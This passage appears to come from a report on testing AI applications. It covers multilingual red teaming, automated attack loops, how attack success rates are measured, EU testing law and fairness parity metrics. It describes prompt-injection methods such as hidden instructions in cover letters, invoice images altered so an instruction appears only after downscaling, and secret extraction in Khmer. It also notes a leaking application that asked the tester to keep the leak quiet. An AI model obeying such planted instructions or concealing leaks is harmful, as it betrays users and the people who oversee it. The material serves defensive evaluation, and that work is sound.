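- Social and cultural bypasses use politeness, authority or local custom to make a request look legitimate.
- Instructional displacement disguises a request as a technical or office task, so that the application puts the task before its own rules.

The success rates are shares of all the attempts that testers made:

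| Family of attack | English | Regional languages (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | 48% | 59% |
| Token sensitivity | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural bypasses | 38% | 26% |
| Instructional displacement | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that applications were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack in regional languages. The table supports this clearly for token sensitivity and moderately for linguistic asymmetry. It shows almost no difference for instructional displacement, and social attacks worked better in English. IMDA also says the English applications could "effectively" identify the intent behind differently worded requests, but that description is generous because 48% of such attacks succeeded.

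These rates do not carry over to real products. The organisers built weaknesses into the applications, and the easiest one had no meaningful safeguards. Each country worked with one of two models, so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between models. Testers also faced the same seven challenges twice and could reuse what they had learned.

Two of the seven applications also had conventional security faults. One ran code in a supposedly isolated environment that could control its host computer. The other fetched web pages for the user without blocking addresses inside the company's network. Attackers could conveniently exploit both faults through the model, but an ordinary security review should have found them.

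The most difficult group included an invoice-processing application that read images. The attack altered a few pixels in a normal-looking invoice so that an instruction became readable only when the software shrank the image before analysis. A person checking the original would have had no reason to reject it, so a recruiter's check of the attachments is not a sufficient defence for the hiring company.

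The individual observations are more informative than the averages. Testers from Singapore found colloquial Malay more effective than formal Malay translated from English, while a Japanese tester succeeded with very formal language. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but their approach worked much less well on applications in other languages. A company that only translated its English attacks would probably have missed these differences.

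One tester obtained a secret in Khmer on the first attempt but needed 58 attempts in English. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, gives the time needed in English as 1.09 hours. According to the summary, the tester used a logical argument in English and a simple question in Khmer, but according to the full report, the tester used the same generic question in both languages. If the summary is right, the difference in wording might explain some of the gap.

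In another case, the same Khmer question made the application leak its hidden phrase in one run but not in another, and the two runs differed only in that phrase. When it leaked the phrase, the application asked the tester not to tell anyone. IMDA suspects that the random characters of the second phrase split into irregular tokens, which weakened the instruction to keep it secret. Because each version was run only once, the difference could also be due to chance. IMDA recommends repeating such tests and warns against treating a single refusal as proof of security.

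### How automated search works

A person may need several minutes to write an input, read the response and think of a better attempt. Automated red teaming turns these steps into a loop:

1. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an input that might cause the chosen failure.
2. The application answers.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. The generator receives the score and the earlier attempts, and revises the input.

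The loop ends when the score passes a set level or the budget runs out. It searches for the change t in T that maximizes s(f(t(x))), but it does not try every change, so the highest score it finds may be lower than the worst-case score.

Suppose the hiring company wants to find an honest application that leads the assistant to present a career break as a weakness. The generator changes the application, the assistant summarises each version ten times, and the judge counts the unfair summaries:

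| Round | The generator's change | Summaries marked unfair, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a two-year break to care for a parent | 1 |
| 2 | Moves the break to the most recent two years | 2 |
| 3 | Leaves out the reason for it | 5 |
| 4 | Adds a long list of hobbies | 4 |
| 5 | Drops the hobbies and extends the break to four years | 7 |

After round 4, the generator drops a change that did not help and builds on round 3. After fifty runs, the search has produced an input with a recent, long, unexplained break, which the company's own set might not contain.

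Such a search also tends to find the judge's mistakes. The judge in the previous section wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable summaries. If the generator tried 100 variations once each and the assistant handled every one properly, the judge would still report about ten failures, and the generator would concentrate on those variations. A judge that consistently misreads a certain phrase is worse, because the generator will learn to produce that phrase. The company should rerun the highest-scoring inputs and have a person read the results.

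IMDA names two published techniques of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement and Crescendomation. In both, an attacking model writes to the application, scores the reply and adapts. Crescendomation does this over a multi-turn conversation.

Prism Eval, a testing company, used a similar loop on AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for the operator of Singapore's Changi Airport. The search covered six categories of unwanted behaviour: misinformation, manipulation, hate, illegal activity, exploitation and violence. A language model in the tool scored how misleading or unsafe each reply was, and the tool used the scores to refine its prompts. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), a case study from the Singapore foundation that ran the trial with IMDA, also reports that another company tested the chatbot with simulated users. It concludes that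 tests of a real application need techniques and data suited to its setting. A generic attack may reveal whether AskMax can produce hateful text, but a tester needs to know the airport to notice directions to the wrong terminal.

In another case from the trial, AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), testers report that generating hostile prompts automatically took substantial design effort and computing power.

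### Combining people and programs: the CheckMate test

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages people send it on WhatsApp. Its model can search the web, open pages and scan links before it drafts a report, which the service condenses into a short note for the user. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how Advai tested CheckMate for four risks: inaccuracy in normal use, small changes to a scam message that make the service label it genuine, inputs that stop the service working, and harmful content.

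Advai treated the application as a closed box and tested text, images, and images with captions separately. The work had three stages:

| Stage | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tests | 300 prompts from the public set PINT, 100 from the public set BIPIA and 50 of Advai's own | A first indication of weaknesses |
| Human testing | 386 prompts written by experts | Finding ways in which the service fails |
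| Semi-automated testing | 380 prompts written by language models, sent in 1,112 queries | Estimating how often those failures occur |

Human testers searched for kinds of failure. Language models then wrote prompts that kept the tone, format and content of the human prompts but varied the details, to measure how common each kind of failure was. A pattern-matching program read CheckMate's verdicts, classifiers checked for toxic language, and a model judge checked for disinformation and harmful content. People reviewed results at every stage.

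The ready-made tests were a poor guide to overall robustness. CheckMate's instructions and review steps change its behaviour so much that general attacks on language models miss what is specific to the service. These attacks also leave out the human recipient, even though a scammer's message has to deceive both the program and the person who sent it in for checking.

Advai found CheckMate resilient to many kinds of attack and credited the service's design more than the choice of model. CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately, restricts what users can send, involves people in evaluation, and answers each message without a continuing conversation. Advai's explanation is plausible, but the case study gives no failure counts, so it doesn't show how resilient the service was or which feature helped most.

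According to the case study, Advai spent 6 hours connecting to the service, 16 building the semi-automated tests and 115 on human evaluation. Human evaluation took 84% of the 137 hours, even though language models wrote almost as many prompts as people did. Producing variations was also slow because each had to keep the feature under test, such as the deceptive element of a scam message.

These cases suggest that people and automated search are suited to different parts of the work. People notice that a polite phrase carries authority in Japanese, that a scam has to fool its victim, or that a harmless-looking question has an unfair effect. They also think of kinds of failure that nobody has described to a generator. A program can try thousands of combinations, make small improvements over many rounds, and repeat the search after every update. IMDA considers automated search particularly useful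 for edge cases that people would find hard to imagine or write by hand. None of these exercises compared the two on the same application with the same budget, so how much each would miss is still a matter of judgement.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires a small group of companies to carry out adversarial testing. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" have had to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods since 2 August 2025. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced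 models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists adversarial testing among the methods that signatories use to analyse risks.

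Signatories must also test a model thoroughly enough to bring out what it can do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarises the relevant appendix, the methods must be at least state of the art and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. Examples include giving the model more computing time, adding tools and training it further. A provider that only typed in a few simple requests and recorded the refusals would therefore not meet the requirement. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

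Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

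The hiring company rents its model, so the Article 55 duty falls on the supplier, and only if the model has systemic risk. The supplier's tests might not reveal that this assistant follows instructions hidden in a cover letter. The company's own obligations come from another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses, which include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for such standalone systems until 2 December 2027.

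### How much reassurance red teaming gives

Critics often object that red teaming is too loosely defined to reassure anyone. A company can use the term for an afternoon of improvised prompts by its own staff or for weeks of work by outside specialists. IMDA acknowledges that people use it with varying assumptions and scope. The Singapore testers looked only for leaked secrets and unauthorised actions in simulated applications, while Advai looked for wrong verdicts, breakdowns and harmful content in a working service, so their results cannot be compared. Readers learn little from an announcement that a product "passed red teaming" unless it also describes the exercise. An exercise may also find nothing because the testers were inexperienced or ran out of time.

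Defenders can reply that red teaming mainly produces concrete examples of failure, not a certificate. One reproducible example proves that a failure is possible, whatever definition the organisers used and however they chose their inputs. If the hidden instruction in a cover letter works in seven runs out of ten, the hiring company has a fault to fix. In Google's guide, examples of failures likewise inform improvements to models and safeguards.

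The reply is convincing about finding faults, but it leaves the objection about reassurance standing. The Khmer leak is useful evidence even from a few runs, whereas Advai's finding that CheckMate was resilient depends on how hard the testers tried and what they counted as a failure. A company that wants credit for finding few faults should therefore publish its threat model, the testers' expertise, the hours they spent and the number of attempts they made. It can also add other kinds of evidence. In its ARIA pilot, NIST combined red teaming with model testing and field testing, which involves observing people as they use an application in more ordinary ways.

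## What an attack success rate measures

Testers often summarize an adversarial exercise with one percentage, the attack success rate. This is usually the share of goals that the testers reached, not the share of attempts that worked. Suppose the hiring company's testers set 40 goals, such as getting an unqualified applicant recommended for interview, and the judge decides that they reached six. The attack success rate is 15%, regardless of how many attempts they made.

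### The probability behind the rate

The company cares less about those 40 goals than about what real applicants will manage, so it treats the 15% as an estimate of a probability. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this probability has no definite value until the testers state a threat model, which in their version has three parts:

- The success criterion defines what counts as a failure of the application. The judge only approximates it.
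- The distribution of goals covers what attackers want and how common each aim is. The 40 test goals should be a sample from it.
- The conditions cover what attackers know, what they can change and how often they can try.

In the notation used earlier, let x be a goal drawn at random and written as a plain request, let t be the attacker's rewriting of it, and let s be 1 if the application f fails and 0 if it does not. For an attacker who tries once, the probability is

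α₁ = P[s(f(t(x))) = 1]

For an attacker who tries N times, with rewritings t₁ to t_N, it is

α_N = P[s(f(t_k(x))) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to N]

Researchers publish estimates of both under the name "attack success rate", and the second can be many times the first.

### How the counting rule changes the number

Suppose the testers try five goals. For each one they hide an instruction in the cover letter, in four different wordings, and submit each wording once:

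| Goal | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicant recommended | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dismissal for misconduct left out of the summary | No | Yes | No | No |
| Invented employer added to the summary | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another applicant's phone number revealed | No | No | No | Yes |
| A rival's database record changed | No | No | No | No |

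Six of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the single-attempt rate is 30%. At least one wording worked for four of the five goals, so the best-of-four rate is 80%. The best single wordings, B and D, each worked for 40% of the goals. No goal was achieved with all four wordings, so the rate is 0% if every wording must work.

The right rule depends on the attacker. An applicant who can apply only once has about a 30% chance of success. A data thief who applies under several names needs only one success, so 80% is closer to the actual risk. A website that sells applicants a ready-made hidden sentence needs one wording that works widely, so for that threat the company would use the 40% figure. That figure is probably too high, because the testers chose the best wording after seeing the results. They should test B and D on new goals before relying on it.

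If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, it grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

### Three experiments on repetition

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token, such as temperature. They compared it with an established attack that adds a string of nonsense characters to the prompt. On the model Llama 2 13B Chat, their attack scored 0.89 and the established one scored 0.31.

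Huang and colleagues scored the two attacks under different rules. For their own attack, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. For the established attack, they refined the nonsense string over 500 steps and then collected a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. The new attack may still be better, but we cannot tell from this comparison. A fairer test would have given the established attack 392 attempts too, using the strings produced during refinement.

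Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the new attack with 100 prompts, collecting 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Most of the attack's apparent power therefore came from repetition. The settings mattered somewhat more on the smaller 7B model, where the single-attempt rate also rose with temperature.

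The third experiment used the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published, sending each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 attack methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts per prompt, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is little evidence that the best attack works better than repetition. Anyone who proposes a new attack should first show that it beats sending the unaltered prompt the same number of times.

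These Llama models date from 2023, and their rates are not evidence about current products. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and users of a finished product normally cannot set it. The hiring company should repeat its attacks at the temperature its assistant uses.

### Predicting what more attempts would do

Two attacks with the same single-attempt success rate can have very different rates after repeated attempts. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 8 of the 40 goals and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any goal. Both score 20% on a single attempt. After ten attempts, the first still scores 20%, but the second reaches 89%.

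Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed with the number of attempts. An attack that randomly changes a prompt's text started behind another attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A ranking based on single attempts would have misled anyone worried about persistent attackers.

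Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues estimate the later rate from a smaller test. They assume that the success probabilities of the different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If testers have made n attempts per goal, the predicted rate for a larger number N is

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Here α is a property of the fitted curve, not the probability defined earlier. When many goals have almost no chance of success, α is small and the success rate grows slowly with more attempts. If 40% of the company's goals succeeded within 100 attempts and α were 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 76%.

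In their tests, success rates predicted for 1,000 attempts using data from 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. That is accurate enough for planning, but each fitted curve holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals. The method also treats attempts as independent, so a person who learns from each refusal may improve faster than the curve predicts.

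Repeating an attack also adds little information if the attempts are all the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this problem in one of its own tests, which sent the same encoded prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of rounding effects from server batching. Dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts would reveal the problem. A result near 1 means that the attempts differed.

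Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, object to counting lucky successes. Under their rule, an attack prompt succeeds only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all k evaluations. Moving from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the rate for one automated attack fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the rates did not fall, so the decline came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts rather than from attacks that stopped working. The experiment used only ten harmful prompts and fairly old models.

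A company can adopt the strict rule to avoid counting a judge's arbitrary verdicts as successes, but the rule is unsuitable for measuring the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. An assistant that reveals a phone number in one run out of ten has still leaked it.

### Whether the goals are harmful

A sensible counting rule can still produce a rate that measures the wrong thing if the goals do not represent the harm that testers care about. Measurement specialists call this a lack of content validity. For example, many of the prompts from Chu and colleagues broke no policy. Even without any attack, 31% to 52% of the prompts counted as successes, depending on the model, and in categories such as adult content the figure could exceed 80%.

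Chouldechova and colleagues found that most of the ten political prompts were flawed because they asked whether a model could do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. One prompt requested help with a large number of social media posts for a campaign. Llama 3 asked for more details and wrote no posts, but a judge that counts every response except a refusal as a success would record a successful attack. Llama 3 refused the one prompt whose answer would clearly have broken the policy.

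The 83% success rate from plain repetition also comes from the same 160 prompts. It can still be compared with the rates for the 17 attack methods, which were tested on those prompts too, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would do real harm.

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by including only unambiguously harmful requests, such as those for help with chemical or biological weapons. This makes it clearer what a successful attack means, but it leaves out the disputed cases. Attacks succeed less often on this set than on several older ones. The hiring company could not limit its tests to clear cases in the same way, because most of the unfairness it worries about is subtle.

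Success rates are also hard to compare across categories within one test. If attacks succeed on 60% of the fraud prompts and 30% of the violence prompts, the application may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud prompts may be milder.

### Rates from late 2026

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, tested six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test set as 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged a response a violation if it had an offensive purpose and was specific enough to act on.

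Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from another testing company. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse report the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a series of public competitions where every message from a tester counts as an attempt.

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oathout and colleagues, cyber misuse | Share of prompts that produced a violation | 44% for the leading open-weight model, under 16% for every closed frontier model, under 1% for the best two |
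| Gray Swan, chemical misuse | Chance of a break within one attempt | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon |
| Gray Swan, biological misuse | Chance of a break within one attempt | 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon |
| Gray Swan, Arena, November 2026 | Breaks per message | 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The gap between 44% and under 1% is far too large to be due to chance, since it means roughly 800 violations against at most 18. But an attacker who can rephrase a refused request or continue the conversation will have a different success rate from those in the table. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message and multi-message tests even ranked the same models differently.

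An attack success rate depends heavily on whether it counts messages or testers. In one set of Arena results, 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. That is 2.8% of messages, but 1,179 testers (26%) broke the model at least once. They averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that they reused what worked. The per-message rate would be of little use to a company that expects a few determined attackers.

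An assistant could also score 0% by refusing every request, so Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too. They word requests on the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. They also grade the severity of each finding. If a model supplies a working tool for finding security weaknesses, they rate this as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. A plain success rate counts each as one violation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale for grading severity. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale would grade an attack by the capability it gives the user, its scope and how easy it is to use.

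Both firms sell testing. Scale AI tests models for developers, companies and public bodies, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Both firms benefit when customers think the risks are serious, and they may rank models whose developers pay them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark prompts private so they do not end up in training data. This is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are as harmful as they should be.

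The rate may not distinguish between models when attackers have enough skill and time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, though the time needed ranged from about ten minutes to seven hours. When every system scores 100%, the effort needed to break each one is a more useful measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find one method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In July 2026, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all domains. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many methods.

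### When two rates can be compared

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for concluding from attack success rates that one model is safer than another.

First, the two rates must estimate probabilities that are worth comparing. The testers should hold the success criterion, the goals, the attacker's resources and the counting rule constant, and vary only what they want to compare. In a 2025 competition with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. Gray Swan's later rate of 2.8% doesn't necessarily show progress, because the models had changed and the testers and goals may have too.

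Second, each rate must validly measure the probability it stands for. The goals must represent the intended harm, and the judge must not make more errors on one application than on the other. The gap between the two rates must also be larger than chance would explain.

A comparison between two models can still be misleading when the procedure is identical, because one model may have already seen the prompts in training. Not every comparison needs an identical procedure, either. For example, to compare the hiring assistant's behaviour in English and Malay, the company needs different prompts in each language but the same definition of failure.

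MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tries to make comparisons easier by testing each system with and without attacks and using the same evaluators for both. It reports how far the share of acceptable responses falls under attack, so a drop from 95% to 80% is a gap of 15 points. This separates the effect of the attacks from failures that occur anyway, but readers also need the starting figure. A system that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of only two points, yet it gives fewer acceptable responses than the first system both with and without attacks.

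Suppose the hiring company removes hidden text from cover letters and repeats its test on the same 40 goals. Before the change, testers made one attempt per goal and reached six goals, or 15%. Afterwards, they make ten attempts per goal and reach eight, or 20%. The success rate is higher, but the testers also made more attempts at each goal. Because they logged every attempt separately, the company can count only the first attempt at each goal without running the test again. Two of those first attempts succeeded, or 5%. Comparing first attempts suggests that security improved, although the difference between six successes and two is small.

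## Comparing decisions and errors across groups

Attack success rates measure what hostile users can achieve. The hiring company also needs to know whether its assistant assesses ordinary applicants fairly across genders and ethnic groups. A parity test compares the assistant's decisions or errors between these groups. It suits applications that make recommendations or decisions, because a tester can reduce each output to a category such as "interview" or "reject".

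### Counting right and wrong decisions

The company takes 400 applications from its latest hiring round, 200 from women and 200 from men. It knows each applicant's sex from a voluntary monitoring form that the assistant never receives. Recruiters who have not seen the assistant's recommendations decide which applicants meet the job requirements, and their decisions are the reference labels. IMDA advises running the assistant on such a set more than once and fixing unstable recommendations before comparing groups.

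Setting the recommendations against the labels gives a confusion matrix for each group:

| | Women, "interview" | Women, "reject" | Men, "interview" | Men, "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Unqualified | 20 false positives | 80 true negatives | 10 false positives | 140 true negatives |

"Positive" now means a recommendation to interview, so a false positive is too lenient on the applicant and a false negative is too harsh. Half of the women but only a quarter of the men are qualified. This share is called the group's base rate, and the difference between the groups may have nothing to do with ability. For example, the company may have advertised to women through an accountants' network and to everyone else on a general job site.

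Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which group is harmed. The assistant is right about 80% of the women and 90% of the men, but it fails to recommend one in five qualified applicants in both groups. Its accuracy is lower for women because it recommends a larger share of the unqualified women than of the unqualified men, which does those women little harm.

### Four measures and the ideas behind them

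IMDA lists ten parity metrics from one toolkit. Most discussions of fairness turn on four rates, where TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

| Rate | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
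| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The *selection-rate ratio* is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. People who want a ratio near 1 believe that groups should receive interviews in proportion to their numbers, often because they think past discrimination has affected who looks qualified. The ratio does not account for qualifications, so the company could raise it to 1 by picking extra men at random.

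*Equal opportunity* requires the same TPR in each group, so that people who deserve an interview have the same chance of getting one. The assistant meets this standard.

*Equalised odds* requires groups to have the same FPR as well as the same TPR, so unqualified candidates must have the same chance of an interview whatever their group. Here that chance is 20% for women and 7% for men, so the assistant does not satisfy equalised odds. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed both equal opportunity and equalised odds in 2016.

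*Predictive parity* requires the same PPV in each group, so that a recruiter has no reason to trust a recommendation less for one group than for another. The assistant meets this criterion because, in both groups, 80% of the people it recommends are qualified.

IMDA suggests that an employer who mainly wants to avoid missing good candidates should compare true positive rates (TPRs) if a person reviews the recommendations, and positive predictive values (PPVs) if nobody does. A reviewer can catch unqualified candidates the system recommends. Rates can be equal across groups but still poor, so the employer should set a minimum rate as well as a maximum gap between groups.

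### Why the measures conflict

Three of these standards cannot all hold when base rates differ, except in special cases. To see why, take a group of n applicants with base rate p. It contains p × n qualified people, and the assistant recommends a fraction TPR of them:

TP = TPR × p × n

The definition of PPV then fixes the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The group has (1 − p) × n unqualified people. Dividing FP by that number gives the false positive rate:

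FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the women, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For the men, it is 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.07. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only p can differ on the right-hand side, so their FPRs must differ unless their base rates are equal or the assistant never recommends an unqualified person.

The company can still choose which inequality to accept. In each row below, the TPR stays at 0.80 for both groups:

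| Change to the assistant | FPR, women and men | PPV, women and men | Selection rate, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 and 0.07 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Recommends 20 more unqualified men | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.57 | 0.50 and 0.35 |
| Rejects 13 more unqualified women | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.92 and 0.80 | 0.44 and 0.25 |

Both changes achieve equalised odds and break predictive parity. A parity score would not distinguish between them, but rejecting more unqualified women is better for the company because it removes mistakes instead of adding them.

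Chouldechova published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county. The reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, so equal PPVs had to produce unequal error rates. If both groups had the same PPV and TPR, those base rates alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

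A false positive harms the defendant in that setting, but in hiring it favours the applicant. This is one reason the same gap can matter more in one application than in another.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a related result in 2016 for scores instead of yes-or-no ratings. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share turns out positive in every group. As Chouldechova summarises the result, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not. The exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction.

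### Replies to the impossibility result

Some critics argue that fairness does not require all the conflicting measures to be satisfied. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that it might require only calibration. He imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that gives each person exactly their coin's chance of landing heads. Nobody could treat them more fairly, yet the error rates will differ between two rooms if the coins are distributed differently between them. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued similarly in 2018 that error rates depend on how many people in a group are borderline cases, so equalising the rates can mean applying different standards to different groups.

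These arguments show that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. The rates are still useful, because the hiring assistant lacks the access to everyone's true chance that Hedden's predictor has. A higher rate of missed candidates in one group may come from an ordinary mistake, such as misreading foreign degrees.

Others accept the theorem but doubt that it matters much in practice. Andrew Bell and colleagues reported in 2023 that many models come close to meeting several standards at once if testers allow a small tolerance. Their finding fits the equation when base rates are similar. If 45% of the men were qualified instead of 25%, their FPR would be 0.16, only four percentage points below the women's. With the actual base rates, the gap is 13 points, which few people would consider small.

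Ben Green argued in 2022 that analysts should look beyond the formulas and consider why groups differ and what consequences a decision has. The hiring company could advertise more widely, which may bring the base rates closer together. It could also offer borderline applicants a short phone call, so that a wrong "reject" harms them less. I would prioritize these options where they are available, but they do not help the company judge its current assistant.

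Many development teams have not yet started choosing between fairness measures. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 practitioners on four AI projects at a large South American software company. The practitioners found fairness definitions hard to interpret and apply, and mostly tested in an ad hoc way. They also reported too little time, poor data and a lack of suitable tools. The sample covers only one company, and none of the projects screened job applicants.

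### When the reference labels are unfair

TPR, FPR, PPV and the base rate all depend on who is labelled qualified. Suppose the recruiters tend to mark women down for career breaks, and 20 of the 80 women whom they labelled unqualified and the assistant rejected could do the job. Then 120 women are qualified, not 100. The assistant recommended 80 of them, so its true TPR is 0.67 for women, against 0.80 for men. The test misses this gap and gives 0.80 for both groups because the recruiters' labels and the assistant's recommendations have the same bias.

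Past hiring decisions are even riskier as labels, since an assistant that repeated every old preference would score perfectly. COMPAS has a similar weakness because official records of rearrests miss people who reoffended but weren't arrested again. IMDA therefore separates algorithmic fairness, which testers can measure against labels, from the ethical question of whether the labels are fair.

The company can check its labels by having a second panel assess a sample with the career breaks removed. It can also look up how well people performed after it hired them despite a low rating, although it will never have that evidence for those it rejected. If the labels remain doubtful, the selection-rate ratio has the advantage of not using them.

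### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a simple test based on that ratio. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages the group with the lower rate. In IMDA's example, an employer hires 50 of 100 majority applicants and 30 of 100 minority applicants. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, so the employer fails the test.

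An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 may still have acted lawfully, because it can defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The hiring assistant's ratio of 0.5 is well below 0.8, so the company would have to show that genuine job requirements explain the gap. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but his order could not remove the right of individuals to sue.

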